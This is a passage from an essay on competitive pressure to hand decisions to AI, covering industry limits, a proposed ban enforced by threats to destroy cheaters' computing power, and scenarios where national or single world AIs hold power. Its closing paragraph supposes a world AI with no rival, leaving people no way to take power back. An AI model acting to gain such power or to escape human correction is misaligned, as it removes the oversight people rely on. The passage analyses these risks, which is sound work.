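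The pressure to hand decisions to AI varies with the decision. A trading firm may lose money within seconds if it waits for a person. Letting citizens vote on abortion or the school curriculum doesn't make a country lose a war, so people could probably keep the last word on those issues much longer. They would have to protect that role deliberately, because AI companies could influence these decisions through lobbying and campaigns even without competitive pressure.

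Altman and Brockman's limit would protect companies that wanted to go slowly if every serious competitor joined. But the more a company could gain by exceeding the limit, the more tempted it would be to leave. MIRI's ban has the same weakness on a larger scale, which *AI 2040* proposes to address by threatening to destroy cheaters' computing power. That threat has to be credible enough to deter cheating but not so easy to trigger that a false alarm starts a war.

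Handing power to AI would not end competition either if each country had its own AI. Like the generous AIs in Mohseni's model, an AI that cared about its citizens might lose ground to one that spent everything on growth or weapons. Citizens would have given up control and would still face pressure to accept worse terms. Handing power to a single AI for the whole world could end the competition because it would have no rivals, but that would also leave no rival to help people take power back.
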